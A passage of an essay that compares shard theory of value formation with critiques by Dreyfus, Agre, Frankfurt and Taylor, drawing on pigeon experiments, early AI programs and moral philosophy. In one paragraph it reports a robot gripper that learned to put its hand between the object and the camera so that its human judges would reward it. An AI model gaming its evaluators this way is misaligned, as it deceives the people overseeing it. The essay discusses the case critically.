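Miller also argued that if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth, their influence should fade as people grow up, but for many traits it increases. The heritability of intelligence, for instance, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Pope answered that reward continues to act throughout life. An untrained reinforcement learning system behaves at random, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function as it trains. This is a good answer to one of Miller's strongest points, because it means shard theory might have predicted the increase.

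Fuentes and Bird (2022) object more generally to this use of heritability. They argue that it is a correlational measure and doesn't show how much nature contributes compared with nurture. If they are right, we can't tell from a heritability of 40% for political values whether genes shape political opinions directly or through something like a taste for novelty.

The small effect of the family is harder for shard theorists to explain. If praise and punishment build shards, children who grow up with the same parents should end up more alike than chance and genes would make them. One commenter pointed out that most twin studies take place within a single culture, so they cannot detect the values that everyone in that culture shares. People could still learn many of their values from society, but that doesn't explain why parents matter so little to the differences between people. A shard theorist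 can say that siblings have different experiences in the same home and find different things rewarding. That may be true, but it needs evidence about which rewards each child received.

Turner and Miller also disagreed about the evidence from animal behaviour. Miller thought animals' many adaptations for avoiding death make it implausible that genes face much of a constraint. Turner replied that we would see plenty of adaptations even if evolution could not target abstract concepts. He imagined frogs that learn to recognise a dangerous undercurrent but cannot inherit a fear of it, because the undercurrent has no simple sensory sign. Biologists would notice the frogs' other adaptations and overlook the undercurrent. Turner may be right, but in that case the adaptations we see don't support his view either.

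### Learning to want something before trying it

The 2024 review that likened shard theory to conditioning also covers attention and planning. It describes an experiment in which people searched for coloured circles, some of which had earned them money. They became quicker at finding the rewarded colours, which caught their attention immediately. This is close to what shard theory predicts, and to Dreyfus's claim that concerns affect what stands out.

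But the review argues that conditioning is only one kind of learning. People can also direct their attention deliberately, connect experiences from different situations and change their plans as a result. Someone reaching for a juice box may remember that it belongs to a colleague and stop. The review suggests that most of the ideas behind people's long-term plans come from what others have told or shown them. It gives no measurements to support this, but direct reward seems unlikely to account for most of what people know about careers or retirement.

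*Tribal value acquisition* makes the contrast sharper. In conditioning, an animal compares what it expected with what it experienced, and adjusts the stored value up or down. A standard formula for this is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

where *r* is the reward and α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.2 and a reward of 10, a value that starts at 0 rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88. According to *Tribal value acquisition*, people's beliefs and expectations can also create a new value in one step, before they have any experience of the thing itself. A child who learns that her community regards a certain food as unclean might find it disgusting without ever having tasted it.

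The paper assumes that the mechanisms behind this are innate and apparently unique to humans. A shard theorist could reply that earlier rewards taught the child to care about her community's opinion. That would explain why she listens, but rewards or punishments involving the food would still not have produced the new aversion.

### Pigeons that finish what they started

Pope and Turner described a finding about pigeons as awkward for their theory. It concerns the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Some psychologists had argued that only adult humans show this effect, because they overapply a cultural rule against waste. A shard theorist could easily explain such a rule as the product of praise and scolding.

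Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe, in *Sunk Cost*, found the same tendency in pigeons. In one experiment, four pigeons learned that a green key gave grain after 30 pecks and a red key after 10. The researchers then interrupted them partway through the green task and let them choose between finishing it and switching to red:

| Pecks already made on green | Pecks left on green | Pecks needed on red | Average choice of green |
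|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 71.2% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 88.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 95.5% |

Red was always at least as fast as green, and all four pigeons preferred red when they had not yet started on green. With only four birds, the first figure in the table was not statistically significant, but the second was.

The pigeons' choices clearly depended on context, since what they had just done affected what they chose next, but this bias is hard to explain. Pigeons have no cultural rule against waste, so the bias may be partly innate, though Turner doubts that genes can directly specify such biases. Reward doesn't obviously explain it either, because switching to red would have brought food sooner.

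A further experiment suggests that learning plays some part. For four other pigeons, the number of pecks already made on green didn't indicate how many were left. These birds strongly preferred red, however much they had already pecked. A fixed instinct to finish what one has started should have affected them too. The comparison isn't perfect, because finishing green took these birds about 19 pecks on average, compared with 15 in the original arrangement. But red was the better choice in both arrangements, and only these four birds learned to choose it.

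A shard theorist could say that finishing the green task led to food many times, and that this reward strengthened the tendency to finish it even though something else would have worked better. This is plausible, but the second group also got food from the green key during training. Shard theory doesn't predict which group should develop the bias.

The evidence that values depend on context is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement explains why they do. Pigeons, people and at least one small network make choices that depend on more than the outcomes on offer, though larger language models may be more consistent than one would expect from the maze network. Past reward clearly shapes some of this variation. In people, inherited differences and learning from others also contribute, and nobody has yet measured how much of the variation past reward explains.

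## What changes when the critique is restated as an engineering problem?

Shard theorists can test their ideas on a maze network because they describe values as influences that reward builds and that researchers can look for in a circuit. Dreyfus and McDowell do not describe values this way, so a philosophical objection may change when it is restated as a claim about training. Philip Agre took a PhD at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. He had tried to restate philosophical criticism in engineering terms himself, and he describes the difficulties in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997).

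As a student he had sought out critics of AI, including Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, and they got him reading Heidegger. At first he understood very little, because he read every text as the specification for a mechanism. When he later tried to explain the ideas to his colleagues, they interpreted them the same way. They told him that if his alternative was any good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than theirs did.

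### Two meanings of "planning"

Agre thinks this demand was much harder to meet than it sounds, because AI researchers used words like "planning" in both a formal and an everyday sense. In a program, a plan was a data structure, roughly a list of steps that the program worked out and then executed. But researchers also described any orderly human behaviour as the result of planning.

Suppose a critic says that people don't plan their way through making breakfast, meaning that nobody works out a list of steps before getting out of bed. The researcher takes her to mean that nothing in a person's mind puts the steps in order, which sounds absurd. If she then writes a program that makes breakfast without such a list, he can say that it has a plan after all, since it puts the bread in the toaster before pressing down the lever. Using "plan" for anything that puts steps in order protects the theory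 that people follow lists made in advance from criticism, and makes any alternative look like nothing new.

Agre did not think researchers were being dishonest. They needed the everyday meaning because a program that "plans a shopping trip" is an achievement only if "plans" still means something like what shoppers do. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, interprets Agre as seeing AI as a "mathematized philosophy", shaped by metaphors and assumptions that have a history.

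### A pull towards a donut

"Value" also has two meanings in shard theory. Pope and Turner define it broadly enough to include a pull towards a donut. In everyday speech, a woman who feels that pull outside a bakery might say that she values her health, not the donut. Pope and Turner state their definition openly, and a technical sense is legitimate, but it would mislead if evidence about values in that sense seemed to support a conclusion about values in the everyday sense.

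In a 1976 memo, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL and then believed the names were accurate. As a test, he suggested calling such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found it impressive. Turner quotes the memo in *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay that warns alignment researchers about suggestive names. One reader agreed and listed misleading terms, including "shard".

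Here is what happens to three claims when G0034 replaces "value":

| Claim | With the name replaced | What is lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward builds values. | Reward builds G0034s. | Nothing. Researchers can still test it. |
| Which values are active depends on the context. | Which G0034s are active depends on the context. | Nothing. |
| We should want an AI to form values the way people do. | We should want an AI to form G0034s the way people do. | The reason for wanting it. People's G0034s include spite and a weakness for donuts. |

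Pope believes something close to the third claim. He told AXRP that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values, as far as possible, through the same process that forms them in people. He compared this to copying a classical painting. A photograph will match the colours more exactly, but someone who paints a copy by hand may also reproduce features nobody thought to specify, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Filan replied that a camera gives finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope said the analogy fails there because engineers have no equivalent of the camera. In his view, only deep learning has so far produced systems that can do much at all.

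Pope accepts that nobody can write down human values and tries to make this matter less. However, the process that makes people kind also makes some of them cruel, and a copy of it might produce either. To decide which results to keep, engineers need to know which of a person's many influences are worth having, which is a question about values in the everyday sense.

### Pengi and the robots

Agre and his fellow student David Chapman eventually built Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi picked out things, such as the bee that was chasing it, by their relation to what it was doing, and went straight from the situation to an action. A conventional program might instead have kept a list of every block and bee, with coordinates, and searched for a good sequence of moves.

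In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book, Dreyfus quotes Chapman's example of "the-cup-I-am-drinking-from", which refers to a different cup depending on who is drinking and when, and has the purpose of drinking built in. He compares it to Heidegger's account of the hammer and praises Agre and Chapman for making such ideas specific enough to program. But he objects that the programmer had decided in advance which features could ever be relevant. Pengi responded to the bee because Chapman had written the program to do so. It could not have picked out a feature he hadn't provided for, as the man betting on a horse did when he noticed the obituary.

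Agre was also disappointed with Pengi, for a different reason. The program had an overhead view of the game and no body in any particular place, so every part of the screen was potentially relevant all the time. He had wanted an alternative to programs that keep a complete picture of their world, but he found that Pengi was built on some of the same assumptions. He still thought it was worth building, because that was how he noticed them.

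Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, was building robots on similar principles. One robot from his group, Herbert, wandered around the laboratory collecting empty drink cans. It had no central plan. Separate layers of circuitry kept it from hitting things, moved it around and reached for cans, and some layers could override others. The layers look a little like shards, since each affected what Herbert did when the right inputs arrived, but Brooks's group designed them rather than shaping them through reward. Brooks wrote in 1991 that his approach had certain similarities to work inspired by Heidegger but rested purely on engineering considerations, and Pope and Turner could say much the same about shard theory.

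In the 2007 paper "Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian", Dreyfus argued that Pengi and Brooks's robots had avoided the problem of relevance without solving it. When a block of ice was close to Pengi's penguin, he wrote, a rule dictated the response, and the program learned nothing. Brooks's robots reacted to fixed features of their surroundings, whose significance for the robots never changed.

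These objections don't apply to shard theory. Chapman and Brooks decided what would matter to their systems, whereas Pope and Turner say that what matters to an agent is learned. Dreyfus's views on learning are therefore a more useful comparison.

### Dreyfus on reinforcement learning

Dreyfus discussed reinforcement learning in his 1992 introduction, in a part he wrote with his brother Stuart. He liked that such a learner needs no teacher to tell it the right answer. It gets feedback from the world and can adapt when the world changes.

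His example is a device that learns the shortest route across a city without a map. At each intersection *s*, the device keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the distance left to travel. Suppose it takes a street of length *c* to another intersection, *s*′. One standard rule for updating its estimate is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,c + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where α sets the speed of learning. If the device thought it had 900 metres to go, and a street of 300 metres brings it to an intersection that it thinks is 500 metres from the end, the new total is 800. The street looks like a good choice, so the device becomes more likely to take it next time. With α = 0.5, it lowers its estimate for the first intersection to 850.

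Dreyfus thought reinforcement learning fits human skills well. People learn most skills by trial and error, and experts can usually tell how good a situation is even when they can't explain how they know. He mentioned a backgammon program that played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and reached the level of a good human tournament player. He called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction".

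He also thought it would soon get stuck on relevance. He imagines a baseball manager deciding whether to send in a substitute batter. The substitute has a lower average than the current batter overall and against left-handed pitchers, but a higher one in day games. It is a day game and the pitcher is left-handed. More statistics won't settle which of these facts matters, because that depends on the kind of situation, which the manager has to recognise to know which past games to compare it with. There are far too many combinations of features for a program to gather statistics on every one.

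Dreyfus wrongly concluded that substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. Deep networks now handle a huge range of situations that were absent from their training, and nobody has to tabulate the features for them.

Dreyfus's other objection, that somebody has to write the rule for how much reward each step earns, has lasted better. The rule is obvious for a route across a city, but Dreyfus thought that ordinary life offers no simple, objective answer. He said people don't need such a rule, because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of whether what they are doing is appropriate. He added that these may depend on having a living body and growing up in a culture.

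Shard theorists have a good answer to part of this problem. In their account, reward circuits respond only to simple events, and a person's sense of what is appropriate develops from what those rewards strengthen. Evolution therefore did not have to produce a rule that scores every action in every situation.

An engineer still has to choose which events to reward and guess what the system will learn from them. The guess can easily be wrong, as it was with the network that learned to head for the corner as well as the cheese. Dreyfus described this kind of surprise in 1992. When a network responds to a new case in an unexpected way, its designer can say that it failed to generalise, or that it was using a different standard of similarity all along. He illustrated the point with a story, probably apocryphal, about an army network trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network had learned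 to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one.

### Freeman's rabbits

By 2007, Dreyfus had found a model of learning that he thought was much closer to Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. It came from Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, who trained rabbits to associate particular smells with a reward such as water. Freeman recorded the electrical activity across the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. When a rabbit sniffed an odor it had learned, the activity formed a characteristic pattern.

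In Freeman's account, a thirsty rabbit goes looking for something to drink, and a smell activates some of the neurons in its bulb. If a reward follows, the connections between the active neurons get stronger. A simplified version of this rule is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, r\, x_i x_j$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* are the activity of two neurons, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the connection between them, *r* is the reward and η sets the speed of learning. If either neuron is silent or no reward comes, the connection stays as it was. After several rewarded sniffs, the neurons form a group in which activity in a few of them quickly spreads to the rest, so even a faint trace of the smell will produce the whole pattern. Freeman described the pattern as an attractor. A ball released anywhere on the sides of a hollow rolls to the bottom, and in a similar way many slightly different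 sniffs lead the bulb to the same state.

Dreyfus was interested in Freeman's finding that the pattern depended on what the smell meant to the rabbit. When Freeman changed which smells brought a reward, the patterns changed too, although the chemicals were the same. Learning a new smell also altered the patterns for old ones. For example, a rabbit's pattern for sawdust changed after it learned to recognise banana. Freeman concluded that the brain does not store smells as separate records, the way a computer stores files.

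Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, accepted a mechanism in which needs and rewards shape how things come to matter to an animal. This is close to shard theory's story of the baby and the juice pouch, so his disagreement with shard theory can't be about whether reward plays a part. Freeman's evidence is about smells, though, and much more would be needed to explain how a person comes to care about honesty.

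Values may be hard to isolate if each new lesson alters the effects of earlier ones, as it did in Freeman's rabbits. A researcher could test this by training the maze network to pursue a second object as well, then checking whether the channels that tracked the cheese still do so and whether editing them still redirects the network. If not, researchers would have to find each shard again after every round of training, and switching one off might disturb others. This result would not refute Pope and Turner, who have never claimed that shards are neatly separate, but it would make their theory less useful for controlling a system.

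Dreyfus did not expect Freeman's model to produce a humanlike AI. What matters to a rabbit depends on the rabbit's body and needs. He thought that to make a system that found the same things significant as people do, designers would have to model a body very like a human one, with its pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background, and he saw no chance of this. He didn't anticipate language models, which lack human bodies and bodily needs but have learned from an enormous amount of text written by people. It is unclear whether a system can pick up human concerns from that text, or only how people talk about them.

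### Two questions about the same violinist

Londen describes Dreyfus's research programme as a study of how people find themselves in a world that makes sense to them. Dreyfus takes fluent skill as the model for human action and treats deliberation as mostly a fallback for when fluency fails. By contrast, Udell describes shard theory as an attempt to explain the systematic relationships between a learner's reinforcement schedule and the values it ends up with.

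Answering one question completely may not answer the other. Someone might know exactly which rewards led a violinist to care about her tone but be unable to hear what is wrong with a note. The violinist can hear the problem immediately, but she may not know how she came to care about tone.

Pope distrusts introspection as a guide to how minds work. He told AXRP that it shows people what their learning process has produced, not the process itself. He pointed out that ChatGPT is often completely wrong when it describes its own thinking, although its answers are still a kind of evidence. These are good reasons to doubt a violinist's theory about her own brain, but weaker reasons to doubt her description of what she does and notices. Phenomenologists mostly offer descriptions of this kind.

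A description of everyday life can be useful to an engineer even if it contains no mechanism. For a couple of years, Agre filled notebooks with detailed accounts of his chores, such as the time some cutlery kept sliding into the waste disposal while he was washing up. He called these small recurring problems "hassles", and once he had the word he began noticing them everywhere. He recorded what happened and did not try to observe his own mental processes, yet the notes gave him ideas for programs.

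### Phoning one's mother

Restating the critique in terms of rewards and circuits makes it easier to derive predictions and ways to intervene. When a man says that his mother matters to him, he doesn't say what would make her matter less. A shard theorist can predict that if phoning her stopped being rewarding, his tendency to phone would eventually weaken, and can suggest what to reward instead. Researchers can test predictions like this on networks, and may be able to change what a network pursues by editing its circuits directly.

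But the same restatement changes what a motive is. Suppose the man phones his mother every Sunday because she is lonely. Other people can question that reason. If his sister tells him that their mother has plenty of friends and would rather have her Sundays free, he has a reason to stop. In the engineer's description, her loneliness matters through its effect on his circuits. Anyone who wanted him to phone more often could tell him about her loneliness or arrange for something pleasant to happen after each call. Both might work equally well, but only the first gives him a reason he could weigh and reject.

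The philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a similar contrast in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". People usually respond to each other with gratitude, resentment and argument, but they can also step back and see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. He thought this detached attitude has its uses, but that nobody could live with other people if it were the only attitude they took.

Shard theorists can reply that their account includes reasons. The man's thought that his mother is lonely may be what past rewards have strengthened, and if he learns that she isn't, his world model changes and the shard may stop favoring the call. They also propose to train AI systems this way, not people. Developers adjust these systems anyway, so they might as well understand what they are doing.

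The distinction matters for AI systems too. In the discussion of Pope and Turner's 2022 post, one participant said that developers control an AI's rewards and can simply reinforce cooperative behaviour. Another replied that the AI ought to do the right thing for the right reasons. A third mentioned a robot gripper whose human judges rewarded it when it seemed to have picked up an object, so it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. A proponent of shard theory answered that if the theory is right, processes of this kind are the only ones known to have produced human-compatible values, so anyone who thinks they can't work in an AI has to explain why they work in people. This is a fair challenge, but developers still need to tell whether an AI is acting for good reasons or only appears to be.

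### "What's your alternative?"

Engineers reasonably complain that they have to build something, and the humanist critique that people don't maximise a utility function doesn't specify what to build. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, said that the main evidence for their view of the mind as a processor of symbols was the absence of any specific competing hypothesis.

Dreyfus took the need for a mechanism seriously. He admits in his 1992 introduction that he and his brother once suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations, an idea he calls vague and implausible. They had no convincing answer until neural networks became popular in the 1980s. The philosophy also lacks a mechanism. Londen notes that if Dreyfus's followers want to show that beliefs and judgements develop out of practical skill, they need to explain exactly how, and that this work is unfinished.

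Agre agreed that building things is an important way to learn about the world, but he denied that critics must always build. He observed that AI researchers often made claims about human knowledge or learning, then treated building a program that performs better as the only legitimate form of criticism. A program that performs well is not evidence that people work the same way. This applies to shard theory, which is meant to be true of people as well as useful for training AI.

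He also thought that a critic can help with design without proposing a mechanism. If engineers have misunderstood people, the critic should predict what problems this will cause in practice and then check whether they occur. For example, Dreyfus's worries about similarity suggest that a network trained on a narrow set of examples will generalize in ways its designers find strange. An engineer could have acted on that warning without knowing Heidegger's philosophy. The maze network did generalize strangely, and more varied training helped.

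Turner stopped writing much about the theory. He later said he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and "gaslit" by people who told him that everyone already knew all this when they didn't seem to have understood it. Agre had complained about the same reaction. When the established vocabulary is loose enough, readers can fit almost any new idea into it and conclude that it isn't new. In Turner's case, though, some of the claims about earlier work were justified.

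Turner's other reason was that more theory seemed less important while he had not confirmed even his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards for different situations, so he decided to get empirical results, such as those from the maze study. One critic thought shard theorists were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored the more interesting question of how a rational agent could emerge from a collection of shards. Turner replied that he had written about this too. The maze network was too simple to help answer that question.

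## Can shard theory account for people interpreting and judging their own desires?

The maze network sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese, but it could not wish that it cared less about corners. People do have wishes like this, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants to be rid of the craving. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that the ability to side with some of one's desires against others distinguishes persons from other creatures.

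### Two addicts

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor wants to have the craving but doesn't want to act on it, and may take precautions so that he can't. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

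Frankfurt illustrates this with two addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and fights it every time, because he wants to act on his desire to abstain. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The wanton may also have conflicting desires, and he may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the craving. Only the unwilling addict can say that he takes the drug against his will.

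Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons. Pope and Turner's baby, who wants juice and has no opinion about wanting it, is therefore a wanton. Shard theorists need to explain how the baby could grow into someone like the unwilling addict.

### Losing a fear of spiders

Shard theory can account for people interpreting and judging their own desires without adding much. A shard can influence plans about anything in a person's world model, and as a child grows up, her world model comes to include herself. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher who has tried to extend shard theory, points out that some shards will then favour keeping or removing others.

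Suppose a woman can't walk past a bakery without buying a donut. Her health-shard predicts that the craving will lead to many more donuts, so it bids for plans that would weaken the craving. She may also dislike being someone who can't walk past a bakery. A pill that made donuts harmless would separate these two motives. Her health-shard would no longer bid against the craving, but she might still want to be rid of it. A man who is afraid of spiders may book therapy because he dislikes the fear itself, even though he rarely meets a spider.

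Shard theory could describe Frankfurt's unwilling addict as having a strong craving-shard and a second shard, activated by his picture of himself as an addict, that bids against the craving and always loses. Pope expresses the same idea when he remarks that people learn preferences about their own preferences. Frankfurt's account fits shard theory more easily than one might expect, because he says that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person can form them capriciously, without thinking about what is at stake.

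This is enough to distinguish the two people who refuse another drink, one because she doesn't feel like it, the other because he would think less of himself for accepting. If they were each offered a pill that would make them happy to accept the drink, she would have no particular reason to mind, since she would gladly have a drink if she felt like one. He would object to the pill for the same reason he objects to the drink. A shard theorist can predict this difference, because only his refusal depends on how he sees himself.

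It is less clear why a desire about other desires should count as what the person really wants. Gary Watson, in "Free Agency" (1975), points out that someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, and that adding a third order only raises the same question again. Frankfurt had argued that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, so that no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, since refusing to go any higher doesn't explain what gives that desire its authority. He thinks people usually start by asking which action is most worth doing, and their answer leads them to want the corresponding desire to be the one they act on.

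Shard theorists face this problem too, because a shard that bids against other shards is still a shard. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn grows up in a slaveholding town, believing that it is wrong to help a slave escape. When he can't bring himself to hand over his friend Jim, he concludes that he is too badly brought up to learn to do right. Most readers think his sympathy for Jim was a better guide than his disapproval of that sympathy, which he learned from the town. A theory that always gave priority to the higher-order desire would favor the disapproval.

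### Lunch, a swim and a cowardly act

Taylor's 1976 essay "Responsibility for Self", which he later revised as *What is human agency?*, starts from Frankfurt's distinction. Taylor agrees that people evaluate their desires but thinks they do so in two very different ways. A hungry man might put off lunch because eating later will let him swim as well. Lunch at noon happens to conflict with something he wants more, and there would be no conflict if the pool stayed open all afternoon. Taylor calls someone who only ever reflects like this a "simple weigher".

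Suppose the man is tempted to run away when he ought to stand his ground. No change to the timetable would let him both run away and be brave, because bravery partly consists in resisting such impulses. Taylor calls a person who thinks in these terms a "strong evaluator". For a simple weigher, wanting something is enough to make it good, whereas a strong evaluator can want something very much and still judge the desire to be base.

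Strong evaluation requires a language of contrasts. Taylor says nobody can understand courage without understanding cowardice, much as nobody can understand "red" without some other colour words. New words also change the meaning of old ones. Someone who learns to call certain risks foolhardy will probably call fewer risks brave.

*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* describes Taylor's main change to Frankfurt's theory as a move from the desirability of desires to their worth. In its example, a person who preferred vanilla ice cream yesterday and prefers strawberry today has nothing to explain. But someone who stopped caring whether people drowned could hardly dismiss the change by saying that he didn't feel like caring today. He would find it frightening.

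A utilitarian might reply that dignity and courage are just further sources of satisfaction, to be weighed with the rest. Taylor suspects that even committed utilitarians admire the person who calculates clearly, and think this a better way to live than comfortable self-deception. If so, they are strong evaluators too. This is a good reply to utilitarians who feel such admiration, but it doesn't show that their admiration is correct, and Taylor admits he can't resolve the issue there.

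Shard theory can account for all of this. "Cowardly" can be a concept in a person's world model, linked to "brave" and "foolhardy" by what she has heard and read, and some of her shards can bid against any plan that she sees as cowardly. Those shards would bid against running away whatever the timetable. It is harder to explain what happens when she is unsure whether the word applies.

### Cream cake, guilt and resentment

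Taylor's example is a man who struggles with overeating. At first he sees it as a matter of dignity, and finds it degrading that a craving for cream cake can control him. Then somebody persuades him that he is suffering from a childish fear of losing his parents' love, and that the real issues are cholesterol, his weight and how easily he can climb stairs. He still wants to stop eating cream cake, but Taylor thinks this is now a different desire, because the man no longer sees self-control as a way of keeping his self-respect. His shame disappears or becomes something else, rather than surviving as a separate ingredient.

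In *Self-interpreting animals*, an essay from his *Philosophical Papers* (1985), Taylor develops the idea that how people understand themselves partly makes them what they are. He describes this as one of Heidegger's basic ideas. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* explains how it applies to emotions. Taylor thinks emotions involve strong evaluation, so putting them into words can change both how people feel and how they understand themselves.

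For example, Elena feels guilty whenever she refuses to lend her brother money. A friend points out that he has never repaid her and always mentions their late mother when he asks. Elena decides that the feeling is resentment at being made responsible for him. This changes the feeling as well as its label. It is now about his behaviour instead of her own, and it makes her want to confront him rather than apologise.

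This fits shard theory well. A shard's context includes the person's thoughts, so the thought "he is using me" activates different shards in Elena than the thought "I am letting him down". If confronting him goes well, reward may strengthen the new way of thinking. A shard theorist could also predict that it will fade if nothing in her life supports it.

But Elena could also be wrong. Perhaps her brother is desperate and she did let him down, and her friend has given her a flattering excuse. Taylor thinks people's descriptions of their own motives are unusual because "an articulation can be wrong, and yet it shapes what it is wrong about". Calling a brown table black doesn't change the table, but if Elena wrongly calls her guilt resentment, the guilt may fade, making it harder for her to find out that she was wrong.

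Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that people create their values by choosing them. Sartre described a young man who must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the French Resistance, and argued that no reasons could settle the matter, so he could only choose. Taylor replies that the choice is painful only because both claims already matter to the young man. If he had created them by choosing, he could end the dilemma by declaring that his mother no longer had a claim on him. Shard theorists agree with Taylor here, because in their account people don't choose their shards. The young man's concern for his mother would keep influencing him whatever he declared.

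### Being a teacher

In *Being and Time*, a carpenter hammers in order to fasten something, and fastens it in order to make a shelter. Heidegger thought such a series ends in a way of being someone, which he called the "for-the-sake-of-which". In his 1991 commentary on the book, Dreyfus gives the example of a teacher who uses chalk in order to draw a chart on the blackboard, as a step towards explaining Heidegger, for the sake of being a good teacher.

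The teacher can finish the chart by noon, but being a teacher is a different kind of aim, one she never completes. Likewise, a father can get his daughter through school, but when she graduates he still has to work out how to be her father.

A shard theorist can explain much of this. The teacher's world model includes a picture of herself as a teacher, and shards attached to that picture may bid for staying late to help a student, even when nobody will thank her. Like the juice-shard, these shards don't need an end point.

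However, the picture itself can come into question. If her school tells her to spend the whole term drilling students for an exam, she may ask whether this is teaching at all. She can't answer by checking which plan best matches her picture of a teacher, because she is trying to find out whether that picture is right. Taylor cites Heidegger's formula that a human being's own being is at issue for it, and takes this to mean that people's basic evaluations are always open to such questioning. A shard theorist can say that her other shards and what she hears from colleagues will change her picture. That explains how she might reach an answer, but she is asking which answer she should reach.

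### Staying silent in a meeting

Nadia is a junior engineer. In a meeting, her manager blames her colleague Tom for a failed test. Nadia knows that the manager skipped a safety check himself, but she is afraid of him and says nothing. That evening she tells herself that she was being tactful. A week later she decides that she was a coward. The following table describes what happened in both vocabularies:

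| What happens | In terms of shards | In Taylor's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The manager blames Tom | The manager's tone activates a fear-shard, which bids for silence. Shards for fairness and for Tom's friendship bid for speaking up. | Nadia is tempted to do something cowardly. |
| She hesitates | A shard that responds to her picture of herself bids against letting someone else take the blame. | She wants to be an honest and courageous person, and staying silent is incompatible with that. |
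| She says nothing | The fear-shard has the strongest influence. | She gives in to her fear. |
| She calls it tact | This thought does not activate the shards that object, so she feels better. | She misinterprets her motive, which makes it harder for her to see what she did. |
| She calls it cowardice | This thought activates the shards that object, and they may win next time. | She sees what she did. |

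For most of the story, the shard theorist's description is at least as informative as Taylor's. It suggests what would have made Nadia speak, such as the manager leaving the room, and how a friendly response to her first objection might make a second more likely. The two descriptions differ in the last two rows, where the shard theorist sees Nadia describing her silence in two ways, each of which changes what she is likely to do next, while Taylor sees her making a mistake and then correcting it.

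If "cowardly" is only one more learned influence on Nadia's decisions, then saying that she was wrong about what courage required means only that she later responded differently. Somebody might have talked her out of her second judgement as easily as she reached it. A shard theorist could describe that change equally well, but could not say that her judgement had become worse.

### Fear and cowardice

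A shard theorist's best reply is that people learn to put their motives into words. When Nadia was small, adults called some of her actions brave and corrected her when she misused the word. If she called a friend a coward for avoiding a vicious dog, her mother might have explained that the friend was being sensible. Later she learned to judge her own thoughts in the same terms, and those judgements now strengthen some of her shards and weaken others. So shards can produce strong evaluation and also be shaped by it.

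This reply explains more than change, because it allows that Nadia could be mistaken in several ways. She may have the facts wrong if, for example, Tom asked everyone to stay quiet because he was about to report the manager himself. She may also be wrong about how she will feel about her silence in a year.

She can even be wrong about her own motive. If fear kept her quiet, then "I was being tactful" is false, even if it makes her feel better. If researchers could switch off her fear-shard and replay the meeting, and she then spoke up, they would have good evidence that her motive wasn't tact. Nobody can do this with a person, but experiments like the one on the maze network show what such a test would involve. On this point shard theory may improve on Taylor's account, since Taylor holds that some interpretations of a motive are more truthful than others but offers no independent way to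 check them.

However, the experiment would show only that Nadia was afraid. Suppose another engineer, Priya, stays silent in the same meeting out of equally strong fear. Priya would have to leave the country if she lost her job, her children are settled in school, and Tom has written proof of what happened. Many people would call her silence prudent. The same kind of shard produced both silences, and it may have bid just as strongly in both. Calling Nadia's silence cowardly means judging that what she risked did not justify leaving Tom to take the blame, and no measurement of her fear could establish that.

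A shard theorist could add all these circumstances to the context and predict, perhaps very accurately, that most people will call Nadia a coward and Priya prudent. But McDowell's point about kindness applies to courage too, and the prediction doesn't show whether most people are right.

### Can reflection settle what is right?

One way to fill the gap is to say that a judgement is correct if the person would still endorse it after enough reflection. This is attractive because it doesn't require a standard outside the person. It also explains why "tact" was a mistake, since Nadia could believe it only while she didn't think about it too carefully.

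The trouble is that reflection can lead to more than one stable result. Let *c* measure how strongly Nadia believes that her silence was cowardly, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose that each time she thinks it over, she mostly remembers details that support the view she already leans towards. A simple formula with this property is

$$c_{\text{new}} = 3c^2 - 2c^3$$

If she starts at 0.6, her belief rises to 0.65, then 0.72, and eventually gets very close to 1. If she starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.35, then 0.28, and ends up close to 0. In both cases further reflection barely changes her final view, so she would fully endorse it. But her silence can't have been both cowardly and not cowardly, and her mood at the start determines which view she reaches.

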